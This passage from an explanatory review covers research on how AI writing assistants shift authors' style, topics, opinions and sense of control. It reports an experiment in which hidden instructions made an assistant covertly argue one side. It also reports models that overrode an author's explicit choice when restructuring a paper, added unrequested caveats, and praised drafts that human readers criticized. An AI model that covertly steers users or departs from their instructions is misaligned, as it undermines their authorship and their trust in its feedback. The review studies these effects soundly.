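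It isn't clear whether the participants or the encoder judged the participants' style more accurately. People may have overlooked traces of the model, but the encoder may also respond to features that people don't consider part of their style. One participant added two sentences to a draft, with a typo and two missing spaces after commas. The same person had left out every space after a comma when writing alone. The addition raised the draft's similarity to that writing from 0.57 to 0.80, but only to 0.70 once the researchers corrected the slips, so the slips accounted for almost half of the gain. The example also shows that a short addition can raise the score a great deal without any change to the model's sentences.

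Baumler and colleagues point out that participants wrote the unaided texts for different tasks from the edited ones, so the scores may understate how much of their style they recovered. A person's apology might reasonably differ in style from their wedding vows. But this can't easily explain why the drafts stayed closer to the model, because the researchers used the same tasks for the model-written comparison texts as for the unaided ones. A bigger limitation may be that nobody was going to receive these letters, and people apologizing to a real friend might edit more carefully.

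### What authors take back

The edits give some idea of what people notice. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, even though the model had worked from their notes. Some participants switched to British spelling or added religious language to eulogies. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts.

Participants removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes, although many people know em dashes as a sign of AI writing. Participants also rarely removed ordinary words that the model overused. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts, and participants deleted each word only twice.

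Some participants put more effort into editing than others. One edited an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant. The draft said the writer had felt the friend "dismissed my worries about my job". The participant inserted "wrongly" before "felt" and replaced a line about causing pain with one about causing "a bit of a scene". The letter's similarity to the participant's own style rose by 0.20. Another participant changed the greeting and a few words in a set of wedding vows but left nearly every promise as the model had phrased it. The edited vows were slightly less like the participant's own writing than the draft had been.

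Authors seem to undo more of the model's influence when they have a reason to stand out, at least for product pitches. Having a plan may also help, since the story writers, who had all made an outline first, removed most of the extra similarity under either reward, while the pitch writers rewarded for quality kept about two thirds of it. But the tasks differed in other ways. Every good pitch had to include the same facts, and people rewarded for clear and accurate text may have kept the model's version because it already met that standard.

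The effect of caring about style is less certain. Baumler and colleagues found that editing reduced similarity to model-written text about twice as much when participants gave style the highest importance rating as when they rated it lower. But when style got the highest rating, the drafts had started out more similar to other model-written text, and the researchers estimated that similarity after editing was about 0.69 in both cases.

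In both of Jo and Raghavan's trials, people who reported more experience of writing with AI kept more of the model's text, so experience doesn't seem to protect authors from the model's influence. They may have learned to trust the model, or cared more about quality than about being different.

The experiments also differ on whether authors notice how much of the model's writing remains in their text. Heavy users in the essay trial knew that their essays didn't sound like them. Baumler and colleagues' participants, who had edited their drafts, thought the results did sound like them, and story writers who had kept most of the model's text still described making it their own. The tasks and questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a little editing can make a text feel like the author's own while much of the model's style remains. A novelist rereading her manuscript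 may find it harder to recognize a passage as the model's if she has lightly revised it than if she pasted it in untouched.

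## How writers yield or keep control during a session

A finished text can show how much of a model's writing a writer kept, but not how she came to keep it. To learn that, researchers have to follow the session and record what the model suggested, what the writer did with it and how much control she felt she had.

### An assistant that takes sides

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third, chosen at random, wrote alone. The others had an inline assistant, running on GPT-3, that suggested continuations of their text whenever they paused. Half of this group received suggestions supporting the view that social media is good for society,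 and the other half received suggestions supporting the view that it is bad.

A hidden instruction at the start of the text kept the assistant on its assigned side until a writer argued strongly for the opposite view. The assistant then tended to follow the writer, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side.

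People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with an assistant that favored it were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with an assistant that criticized it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. People with an assistant still typed an average of 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model.

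Some participants probably accepted suggestions because they wanted to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant shifted the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. This doesn't show that slowing down protects a writer, because participants chose their own pace and the slower ones may have cared more about the question. Haste also can't fully explain the shift, since the slower writers' posts shifted too.

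Opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had the opposite effect. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Jakesch and colleagues didn't test whether they lasted.

Few participants noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Of those who shared the assistant's view, 10% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. Only about 20% of them thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed with it.

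The gap between the groups was there from the first sentence instead of growing as people wrote, which suggests that the assistant had not persuaded them argument by argument.

### Writing by reacting

To look for the mechanism, Bhat and colleagues reanalyzed 1,291 of the original sessions and recruited 19 new people to write about the same question with a similar assistant. Right after writing, each new participant watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it at the suggestions and asked what the writer had been thinking. The researchers divided what they heard into three stages.

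The process starts with what researchers call attention capture. When a writer pauses to search her memory for ideas, as Hayes and Flower described, an inline assistant fills the pause with a sentence. One participant, a trained writer, described stopping to compose a thought and finding a sentence already there: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The participant began typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

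The writer then decides whether to include the sentence. Bhat and colleagues call this agreement-governed inclusion, because writers usually judged a suggestion by whether they agreed with it. Often they applied a weaker test. One participant kept sentences because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say." Others admired the prose and took it as a sign of expertise. Two said that after about four sentences they had begun to trust the assistant and accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

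In the last stage, post-hoc personalization, writers made the accepted text their own by swapping "however" for "but," cutting words and adding examples from their own lives. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt the need to explain why they had said it and wrote about a personal experience. The experience and the wording were the participant's own, but they supported a point the assistant had chosen.

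Rejecting a suggestion didn't always restore the writer's own direction. Two participants who disliked the assistant's favorable suggestions felt moved to argue against them. They kept their opinions, but the assistant still influenced which points they discussed.

One participant had planned to write "more on the positives" of social media, but the assistant kept suggesting criticisms about fake news, mental health and harassment. The participant had not planned to discuss these topics but accepted the suggestions because, although negative, "they weren't wrong!"

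The participant's test was reasonable for a single sentence, since each criticism was true. But the plan was for a mostly positive essay, and true criticisms could still upset that balance. To keep to the plan, the participant also needed to ask whether each suggestion belonged in such an essay. The novelist in the earlier example made the same mistake with the line about the mother standing in the doorway. She asked whether the line worked, which it did, but not whether it made the mother more sympathetic.

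Whether the essay drifted depends on whether its author noticed the change of direction while writing. The participant acknowledged the change after watching the replay, which suggests that they hadn't noticed it earlier and that the essay had drifted. Another participant's essay is harder to classify, because they could see that they had deviated from their "original neutral stance" but said they were fine with it. They may have knowingly changed their mind as they wrote, or approved of the result only when they watched the replay.

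The interviews can't settle such cases because no participants wrote down a plan before starting. The interviewer asked about plans afterwards, while showing participants the suggestions and inviting them to look for similarities with their own sentences. Those questions might have led some participants to see more influence than there was, or to describe a vague first thought as a plan. With 19 participants, the interviews can show that this way of writing occurs, but not how common it is.

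### Suggested topics and written topics

The session logs cover many more people. Bhat and colleagues could separate the suggested text participants accepted from the text they typed themselves. They also used language models to sort both the suggestions and the participants' writing into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness, and addiction and distraction. In the group with the critical assistant, for example, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text.

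They then estimated how closely the topics people wrote about followed the topics they had seen.

| Estimate | Whole text | Text the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the writing for each point of its share of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Variation in topic shares that suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
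| Odds of writing about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion on it | 3.97 times higher | 1.65 times higher |

If 20% of people would write about privacy without prompting, the odds are one to four. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 gives a probability of about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 gives about 29%. The second result matters more for control because it is based only on words that participants typed themselves.

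These estimates probably overstate the effect, though. The assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed, so a person who brought up privacy was more likely to get a suggestion about privacy. Some topics, such as keeping in touch with friends, are also common in people's writing with or without an assistant, and a model trained on that writing will suggest them often. Either pattern would produce a correlation between the suggestions and what people wrote, even if the suggestions had no effect.

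The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random. People with the favorable assistant gave more space to global connections than people who wrote alone, and people with the critical assistant gave more to addiction, bullying and loneliness. Unless these differences arose by chance, the assistants caused them. It is less certain how much of the effect came through sentences that people typed themselves, and Bhat and colleagues say their work isn't strictly causal. They reanalyzed the original data, so their figures help explain the 2023 result but don't replicate it.

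Participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on the screen for nearly two minutes of a four-minute session. The researchers estimate that people spent at least about 40 seconds evaluating them, which left less time for thinking of their own points.

### How far this applies to ordinary assistants

GPT-3 is several generations old, and few writers use an assistant secretly instructed to argue for one side. The model needed repeated hidden instructions because it otherwise tended to adopt the writer's view. An ordinary assistant might therefore do less to redirect a writer who has already taken a clear position in the draft.

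But a default style resembles a hidden instruction in that it influences every suggestion, whether or not the author asked for it. An assistant that tends to write mothers as kind could influence a novel much as the critical assistant influenced these posts. A newer model might also write more convincing suggestions, which would matter if people accept sentences partly because they admire the prose.

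The interface may affect a writer's control as much as the model does. Inline suggestions appear unasked where the writer is looking, while she is still deciding what to write. In a chat, she has to stop and ask, so she has at least some idea of what she wants before she reads the answer. Studies of chat sessions can show whether having that idea first is enough to keep her in control.

### Confidence and trust from turn to turn

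In Park and colleagues' study, 302 people had up to 30 minutes to write an essay of at least 300 words, with gpt-4.1 in a chat panel beside the editor. The topic came from an American high-school exam, and those who wrote the best tenth of the essays earned double pay. Participants made 1,410 requests in total. Before each new request, they rated their confidence in completing the essay alone and their trust in the model from 1 to 7, so the researchers could track how both changed as they wrote.

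On average, confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111. The average session had 4.67 turns, so each changed by about half a point over a session. The trend can't continue for long, because at that rate a writer who began at 7 would reach the bottom of the scale after 52 turns. The study is therefore of little use for predicting where a novelist's confidence would settle after a year of work with an assistant.

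The average also hides large differences between people. Park and colleagues sorted them by how their confidence changed:

- 56.6% were stable, which means that their rating never moved two points from where it started, or only briefly rose and fell by less than that.
- 27.5% declined, ending at least two points lower than they began.
- 10.9% recovered, falling by at least two points and then returning to within a point of their first rating.

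Most of the others gained confidence. The three main groups had all started with an average of about 6, so the people who declined hadn't been less confident to begin with.

With starting ratings that high, however, declines would outnumber gains even if ratings changed at random, because someone who begins at 6 or 7 can fall by two points but cannot rise by two. The first rating was also about academic writing tasks in general, while the later ones were about this essay, which some people may have found harder than they expected. And because everyone had the model, there is no way to tell how far confidence would have fallen among people writing a timed essay without it.

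People who trusted the model more lost confidence in their own ability more slowly. The researchers' estimates imply a fall of about 0.08 points per turn for someone whose trust was a point above average and 0.15 for someone a point below. Trusting a model therefore doesn't necessarily mean losing confidence in oneself.

### Asking for edits or for feedback

Writers whose confidence declined devoted a larger share of their requests to editing than those whose confidence stayed stable. They also more often asked for a draft and then an edit, or for one edit after another. Writers whose confidence recovered asked for more reviews of their writing than those whose confidence declined.

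People who declined had more of the model's wording in their final essays than those who stayed stable, and their essays were closer in meaning to the model's material. They also felt less like the author and less in control. Those who recovered felt more like the author than those who declined, but less than the stable group. They rated their control lower than the stable group did and about the same as those who declined. Their use of the model's wording didn't differ clearly from either group's.

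Park and colleagues suggest that writers who request edits hand the model decisions about the text, whereas those who request feedback keep those decisions. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and fits other explanations. A writer may request edits because something else, such as tiredness or a difficult topic, has made her doubt her own. Or seeing an instant, polished revision may make her doubt herself. These effects could also reinforce each other, with each edit making her more likely to request another.

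The evidence about feedback is especially weak. Only 105 of the 1,410 requests were for reviews, and only 33 people recovered. Session length may also explain any link between the two, because only people with enough turns for a fall and a return could count as recovering, and people may ask for reviews mainly late in longer sessions, when they have a full draft to show. A better test would randomly assign writers to a model that only comments or one that only edits.

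Feedback may still lead a writer away from her plan, even if it protects her confidence. Suppose the novelist had asked the model what was wrong with chapter six, and its answer was that the mother's absence from the graduation needed a reason. She might then have invented the double shift and written the sentence herself. She would rightly feel that the words were hers, but the mother would still have become more sympathetic.

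Park and colleagues couldn't have detected such a change, because they didn't ask participants what they meant to argue before they started.

### When writers record their opinion first

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked each of 1,501 British adults about three political proposals. Before seeing any AI text, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph explaining their view. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

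Participants changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of those changes were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Just over half of those who preferred it said they did so because it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI. When the same writers used AI, they seemed about 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed friendlier and less angry. The models had no instructions to take a side, and all three changed readers' impressions in broadly the same ways. The changes were smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

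Writers disliked the idea of some of these changes, including appearing more extreme, so Röttger and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. A new group of writers saw messages such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred.

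The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept the changes. But a writer could believe a general warning, reread her own paragraph and still not see whether it has the problem, or in which sentence.

Some of the writers may have been right. A person's own paragraph can understate her view, and a clearer one may seem more extreme because it expresses that view fully. Readers' different impressions show that the two paragraphs communicate different things, but not which is closer to what the writer meant. The study covers only one paragraph and one round of editing, so it shows how readily people approve a model's version of their opinion, but not how far a text drifts over a long session.

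### Why feeling in control is weak evidence of control

The participants Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One said they had not been influenced at all, since they had turned some suggestions down. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of the opinionated assistant, told AIhub in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" and seems more like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

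A writer who can reject any suggestion still doesn't control which suggestions appear. Suppose she agrees with eight in ten favorable claims about social media and eight in ten critical ones. If an assistant offers her five of each and she keeps those she agrees with, she ends up with about four favorable claims and four critical ones. If it offers one favorable claim and nine critical ones, she ends up with about seven critical claims and probably one favorable one. Both times she rejects about two of the ten suggestions and includes none she thinks is false. She would feel equally in control in both sessions, but her second essay would be much more critical of social media.

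Writers' feelings are some evidence of how much control they kept. In Park and colleagues' study, the group that used more of the model's wording felt less in control, and the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial could tell that their essays didn't sound like them. People seem to notice when a model has written much of their text, but they are less likely to notice when it has supplied the topic of a sentence they typed or left out a point they would otherwise have made.

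Checking the finished text against one's own opinion is also unreliable, because the opinion may have changed along with the text. More people agreed with the opinionated assistant's view after using it, so an essay that had moved toward that view would seem to them a fair statement of their own. Their memory of their earlier opinion may also have shifted. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end what they had believed before the task, to avoid committing them to a position. The groups' answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation, although random assignment should have made their real earlier opinions about the same. A difference that small could be partly chance, but it is a good reason to write down a plan before the session starts.

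Memory of who contributed what also fades. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and sentences they had produced with the chatbot's help.

Participants were worst at identifying the source of ideas that had come from working with the chatbot but that they had written up alone. Their odds of being correct were 95% lower for these ideas than for ideas they had both thought of and written up themselves. The corresponding fall in accuracy is smaller. If people were right about 95% of their unaided ideas, for example, they would be right about 49% of these, no better than guessing between two answers. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

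The task was much simpler than writing a book, and an idea produced "with" a chatbot may sometimes have been the person's own. But reactive writing produces the combination that is hardest to remember, an idea from the model in the writer's own words. A novelist who returns to her draft after a week and looks for the model's influence may therefore miss the passages where she put its ideas into her own words.

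## What creative writers report, and records of long projects

Most of the experiments so far gave people a topic and a time limit, so few participants had a plan they had cared about for long. Writers working on their own stories often have such a plan, and an interviewer can ask about the parts they never wrote down. But writers can only describe the changes they have noticed.

### Early complaints about softened stories

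Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, commissioned 13 published writers to spend eight weeks on a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The writers used Wordcraft, an editor that ran on Google's LaMDA model, and each kept a journal and gave two interviews. Nearly all of them found Wordcraft's default voice bland and rather elementary. The poet Michelle Taransky found that "the software seemed very reluctant to generate people doing mean things." Yudhanjaya Wijeratne invented a fantasy town whose heroes were cartographers and builders, but the tool kept pushing the story toward a warrior fighting off invaders. When Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas wrote a romance between two women, the tool kept suggesting that she add a man or have the women talk about friendship.

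These defaults could have had several causes. LaMDA's developers had trained it to be a safe and sensible conversation partner, which may explain the shortage of mean characters. The model could also read only 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, at a time, so it could be continuing a story without access to all of it. Several of the examples in the tool's hidden instructions featured someone called Sarah, and Wordcraft tried to put a Sarah into every participant's story. The writers couldn't see those examples, so they couldn't know where she came from.

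Wijeratne, Robin Sloan and Aaron Winslow each gave up the story they had planned and wrote the one Wordcraft's output seemed to lead toward. Winslow had more fun that way and thought the results were more original. All three made the change knowingly, so their intent developed rather than drifted, although the tool's limits prompted the change.

In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) asked 15 theatre and film professionals to write a script in a two-hour session with Dramatron, which ran on DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The writer supplied a log line, a summary of the story in a sentence or two. Dramatron then generated characters, a plot outline and dialogue, and the writer could edit or regenerate each of them. Participants found the results too literal and lacking in subtext. One compared them to student work, where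 "a character comes into play and says right what they want." Of the 13 people who answered a survey, 77% said they had been able to express their creative goals, but more than half didn't feel they owned the script.

Participants edited the plot outline less than any other part of the script. When they chose between versions of a scene, they didn't favor the one that shared the most words with their log line, and if anything they preferred versions that shared fewer. One said they would take the suggestion furthest from their own, "because I already know what is in my head." A writer who uses a model for surprises wants it to depart from her first idea, so a measure of distance from the log line would count the departures she wanted as drift. Using the log line as a baseline also assumes that writers know their story in advance. One participant objected that playwrights often find out what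 a play is about by finishing it.

LaMDA and Chinchilla are now several generations old, so these complaints aren't evidence about current assistants. But writers who used a much newer model in 2026 made some of the same complaints.

### Ownership without voice

Andersson and Elmqvist interviewed five experienced writers after each spent three days developing a story of their choice with DeepSeek-V3.2. In their tool, TombWriter, writers plan scenes as short descriptions of action before the model produces any prose. All five considered the story theirs, for different reasons. One asked, "If not for me, would this exist?" Another felt more ownership when the model stayed close to the original vision, and a third felt ownership because the premise and characters were their own.

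Several of them also said that the text had lost their voice. One reported feeling "really in control up until the last step," when the model turned the plan into prose. The same participant hesitated to claim text that was obviously written by AI, so the sense of ownership may depend partly on what readers would think.

A participant who was working on a novel said the characters were not speaking or acting as they "behaved in my head." Part of what this writer called a loss of voice was a departure from unstated intent, which only the writer could report and which counts of contractions or pronouns would not detect.

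The same writer welcomed surprises from the model as long as they were "consistent with the intention." The writer didn't mind an unexpected insult from a prickly character, but was frustrated if the character suddenly became vulnerable and cried. The invented novelist could use this test on the mother in her book. When the mother waits in a doorway, only her action is surprising, but after several such surprises she has become a different person.

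Two participants said the model reduced characters to types. One said it had stereotyped the traits they specified, whereas they would have played with and subverted the stereotypes. The model also helped one writer by picking up a religious element in the story that the writer had forgotten.

A sample of five can show that writers may feel ownership of a text while losing their voice, but not how often this happens. The model also wrote the first draft of all the prose, which made a loss of voice likely. Heavy users in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues showed a related split between voice and satisfaction, which isn't the same as ownership.

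It is less clear why all five of these writers felt they owned their stories when most of the Dramatron group did not. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that effort may partly explain this, because their participants had to specify characters, scenes and actions before they got any prose. If so, the feeling of ownership reflects how much work a writer did, and she could feel it even about a story that has departed from her plan.

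### What writers count as their contribution

Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed nine professional and nine non-professional writers after each had spent 15 minutes with an assistant. The title comes from a novelist who compared writing with AI to using packaged pancake batter. He said people felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the makers told them to add an egg, which wasn't necessary but made the pancakes feel homemade.

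Some participants judged ownership by effort. One said they would need to be able to say they had "sweated it out." Professionals tended to judge it by style and wording, and non-professionals by ideas.

The researchers also tested whether the look of an assistant affects these feelings. Every participant used GPT-3.5 Turbo to add about 100 words at a time to a story. A third asked for text in a chat with an assistant called Wordsworth, a third used a panel of menus and sliders, and a third pressed a button decorated with a quill and sparkles. The sliders, labeled "creativity" and "verbosity," did nothing. One participant still said that being able to change the settings gave them more control and confidence, while another noticed that the sliders made little difference.

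Carrera and colleagues conclude that the chat interface encouraged writers to think of ownership in terms of ideas, but the evidence for this is thin. Non-professionals tended to value ideas whichever interface they used, and three of the four people quoted in support were non-professionals, one of whom had used the sliders rather than the chat. The pointless sliders are better evidence, because they show directly that people can feel in control when they have no control.

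Two of the professionals described a way of working that makes drift especially hard to measure, because an assistant can't check its work against intentions the author doesn't state. The novelist who made the pancake comparison writes to let his subconscious surprise him. The other, who improvises, hoped the model would produce something he wanted "without me telegraphing my intentions outright."

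Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, interviewed 15 writers with varied genres and AI experience and found a similar division between ideas and wording. Writers wanted to keep control of whatever they saw as their main contribution. For academics and other non-fiction writers, this was usually the content, so they wanted to control the planning but would let a model draft, shorten or polish the sentences. Fiction writers cared more about form, so they would accept help with prompts, settings and outlines but wanted to write and revise the sentences themselves.

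The clearest case is a novelist who also writes research papers. In fiction, this writer wants to control "how sentences are sculpted," treats ideas as partly shared by the whole culture, and breaks rules of grammar on purpose. The same writer would happily delegate most of the writing of a research paper, because the conventions are so rigid. What a writer will delegate therefore depends on the kind of text as well as on the person. A hobbyist who writes fantasy kept the dialogue and the characters' thoughts but accepted help with descriptions of places. Writers wouldn't necessarily accept more help from a model that could imitate their style, and one professional said of that idea, "I would feel a little violated."

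The writers were stating preferences, some of them about features they had only imagined, and people don't always act on their preferences. Most participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues were happy to start from a model's draft even where personal style mattered to them, although professional novelists may be less willing.

A writer who protects one part of a text can still lose control of another. A fiction writer who writes every sentence herself but takes her outline from a model could keep her voice but lose the unresolved ending she wanted. When a model polishes an academic's sentences, it can change "may" to "is" and alter a claim she thought she had kept under her control.

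### Who made the decisions

Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each about how they use AI at work. The group included 125 people in creative fields, about 60 of them writers, who discussed various AI tools rather than a set task. All 125 mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work, but many also described moments when AI had driven the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas." A musician hated to admit that "the plugin has most of the control."

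Neither of these people was describing a text, and Anthropic doesn't give a number for "many." By contrast, a writer of gamebooks (stories in which the reader chooses what happens next) said their sessions had "only the illusion of collaboration" and that the AI rarely seemed to drive the decisions. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about who makes the decisions in fiction.

Pressure from peers may also have affected the answers. Seventy percent of the creative group talked about managing other people's judgment of their AI use, which gives them a reason to play down AI's role. In the general group of professionals, 65% said AI mainly worked with them on tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. Anthropic's earlier analysis of real conversations with Claude put only 47% of tasks in that category. The samples included different people, and some users may rework a reply after the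 chat ends, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own part in the work.

A web content writer had gone from 2,000 polished words a day to well over 5,000. This bears more directly on drift because, if the working day stayed the same length, the writer now has less than half as much time to work on each sentence and notice whether it has changed.

### How users steer real conversations

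Conversation logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on writers' memory or candor. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The sessions dated from 2023 and 2024. The researchers kept only English sessions with at least two messages from the user, and used GPT-4o to sort the follow-up messages into types.

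Users restated or expanded their first request in roughly 18% to 30% of sessions. They also often asked questions about the result, requested more of it, changed its style or added content. Explicit praise, complaints and polite replies were rare, at 1% to 5% of sessions. When users don't like an answer, they seem more likely to ask again than to say what was wrong.

Their next step also depended on what they were writing. People who wanted a catchy line tended to ask for alternatives. For example, a seller of handmade shoes requested an email subject line and then ten more. People writing professional or technical texts asked questions, often to learn the conventions of the field or get feedback. Those working on scripts and fictional characters often built a long text by requesting one part after another.

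This last pattern is the closest to co-writing a novel. Some of these users gave specific directions for the next part, but others just asked for more, which left the model to decide what happened next. Users who expand on a request over several messages give their instructions piece by piece, and models follow instructions given this way less reliably.

Requests to remove something weren't among the common types. Users may delete unwanted text after copying it out of the chat, which the logs wouldn't record. But if they rarely object in the chat to what the model adds, those additions stay in the conversation, and the model can build on them in its next reply.

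The logs can't show whether a user got the text she intended. She might restate a request because the model misunderstood it, because she had explained it badly or because the first answer had changed her mind. Only in the last case has her intent developed. Similarly, a user who stops replying may be satisfied with the text or may have given up.

The sessions are also short, with two follow-ups on average. The Bing Copilot sample has only about 1.2 sessions per user, so it can't be used to follow a project from day to day. It is good evidence of how people steer a model over a few turns, but an author who works on a book for a year could behave quite differently.

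### One author's paper over several weeks

Tukkinen (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Thinking*, describes spending weeks writing a short academic paper with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Tukkinen set out the intended argument in notes before drafting, then saved the models' drafts and the exchanges with them. These records make it possible to compare the plan with what each model did to it, unlike most of the interview studies.

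At one point, Claude suggested narrowing the paper to focus either on setting several models' outputs against one another or on unequal access to such tools. Tukkinen chose the first, but Claude reorganized the paper around the second. The paper now opened with unequal access and treated one of its own main ideas as a symptom of it. The change was "visible only on reading through."

Reverting was easy because Tukkinen hadn't yet done any real writing based on the new structure. A novelist who had written three chapters from a reorganized outline would have to cut or rewrite them to revert. The shift came from one reorganization, not dozens of small edits, so it resembles a failure to follow an instruction more than slow drift. But the case shows that an author can miss a change to the whole argument when the text is fluent, even after making an explicit choice and while looking for such changes.

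The models also made smaller changes. Tukkinen had written that feedback from human readers improved the paper, and Claude added an unrequested caveat that weakened this judgment. When ChatGPT revised its draft after receiving Tukkinen's notes, it turned the experiences in the notes into illustrations of a theory that ChatGPT had introduced.

ChatGPT also supplied a name for the danger, "articulation capture," in which a writer absorbs a model's framing and mistakes it for her own position. Claude supplied the phrase in the paper's title. Tukkinen kept both because they were short labels for patterns already under observation. That may well be true, but a writer whose thinking had been captured would probably say the same. Notes made in advance can show whether an idea was there at the start, but not whether it would have become the center of the paper without a memorable name.

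The models' own opinions did not help detect any of this. All three praised drafts that human readers criticized, and they sometimes confused the versions and praised whichever one they took to be the latest. Their feedback became more useful after Tukkinen gave them real peer reviews as examples, but once the problems they found had been fixed, their further suggestions began to make the paper worse.

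Tukkinen now insists on reading the final version of any text that has passed through AI, word by word and on paper. That is practical for a paper of a few pages. A 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute, and careful checking is much slower, so a novelist couldn't repeat it after every request to the AI.

The account covers one person and one paper, and its author had set out to push the tools further than usual and write about the result. It is good evidence that a rejected framing can return unnoticed when current models revise a text, but it can't show how often this happens or whether it happens in fiction.

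### Diaries and longer projects

A diary can record changes that a writer would forget before an interview. In *Rambler in the Wild* (2025), participants spent 7 to 10 days writing by speech with a language model's help, and had to finish at least three articles of 500 words or more. Every two days they received a reminder to write and to fill out a survey about the experience. Afterwards, they had an hour-long interview. The frequent surveys could record a change soon after it happened, but the articles were too short to show what happens to one long text.

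In a study by Kobiella and colleagues, young professionals kept diaries about ChatGPT for two weeks. According to Carrera and colleagues' summary, the participants' sense of ownership depended on how central they felt their own contribution was to the task. Research on fiction has often used much shorter tasks. *Vistoria* (2025), which tested a tool for writing stories with text and images, acknowledges that a story of 300 to 500 words doesn't require an author to sustain a voice and a complex plot as long fiction does.

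Grigis and De Angeli studied professional playwrights for seven months, which is closer to the time it takes to write a novel. According to Andersson and Elmqvist, the playwrights maintained that the creative effort was "uniquely their own," yet most of them ultimately rejected the technology as unsuitable for writing plays. If many writers give up like this, those who use an assistant for a whole book are unusual. They may be the best at catching unwanted changes, or the least bothered by them. Novelists' accounts of book-length work could have the same selection bias, because writers who abandoned the assistant early have no co-written book to describe.

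## How far an assistant should defer to the author

A novelist who uses an AI assistant throughout a book will eventually ask for an edit that conflicts with an earlier request. How the assistant should respond depends on its deference norm, the rule for when it follows the author's judgment instead of its own.

Suppose the novelist has reached her last page, where the phone rings nine times and nobody answers. She writes to the assistant, "Have the daughter pick up. The ending needs more weight." In her brief, months earlier, she wrote that the ending stays unresolved.

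One possible norm is to do exactly what the author asked. The assistant has the daughter pick up, doesn't have the mother say her name because the author didn't request it, and doesn't mention the brief. Another is to serve the author's wider purpose. The assistant might conclude that the author cares more about the ending having weight than about the call being answered, so it leaves the phone ringing and cuts the preceding paragraph to isolate the last lines. A third is to follow the author's request but voice disagreement. The assistant writes the page as asked and adds a note that readers will probably take the answered call as a reconciliation, which the brief rules out. It then asks whether the author wants to change the brief.

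Doing exactly what she asked is predictable, but it only works when the request is specific. In the earlier version of this example, she asked for "a slightly weightier ending," which many different sentences could satisfy. If the assistant follows those words without considering her purpose, it will probably fill the gap with its default style, and the vaguer the request, the more it has to fill in.

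An assistant that serves her purpose handles vague requests better, because it can use the brief to choose. With an explicit request, though, it would be overruling her based on a guess, and she may not learn why she got a different page. The note avoids both problems and takes a few seconds to read. If she answers that the brief has changed, her intent has developed, but if she had forgotten the brief, she can restore the old ending before anything depends on the new one.

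### What human editors do

Copyeditors correct spelling and punctuation directly, but when a change might affect the meaning, they write a query in the margin. If a character is at work on page 40 and at home that same afternoon on page 212, the copyeditor asks the author which is right. The author can also write "stet," Latin for "let it stand," beside any correction she rejects. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, a standard American handbook, advises editors to respect an author's style and to know when to make a change and when only to suggest one.

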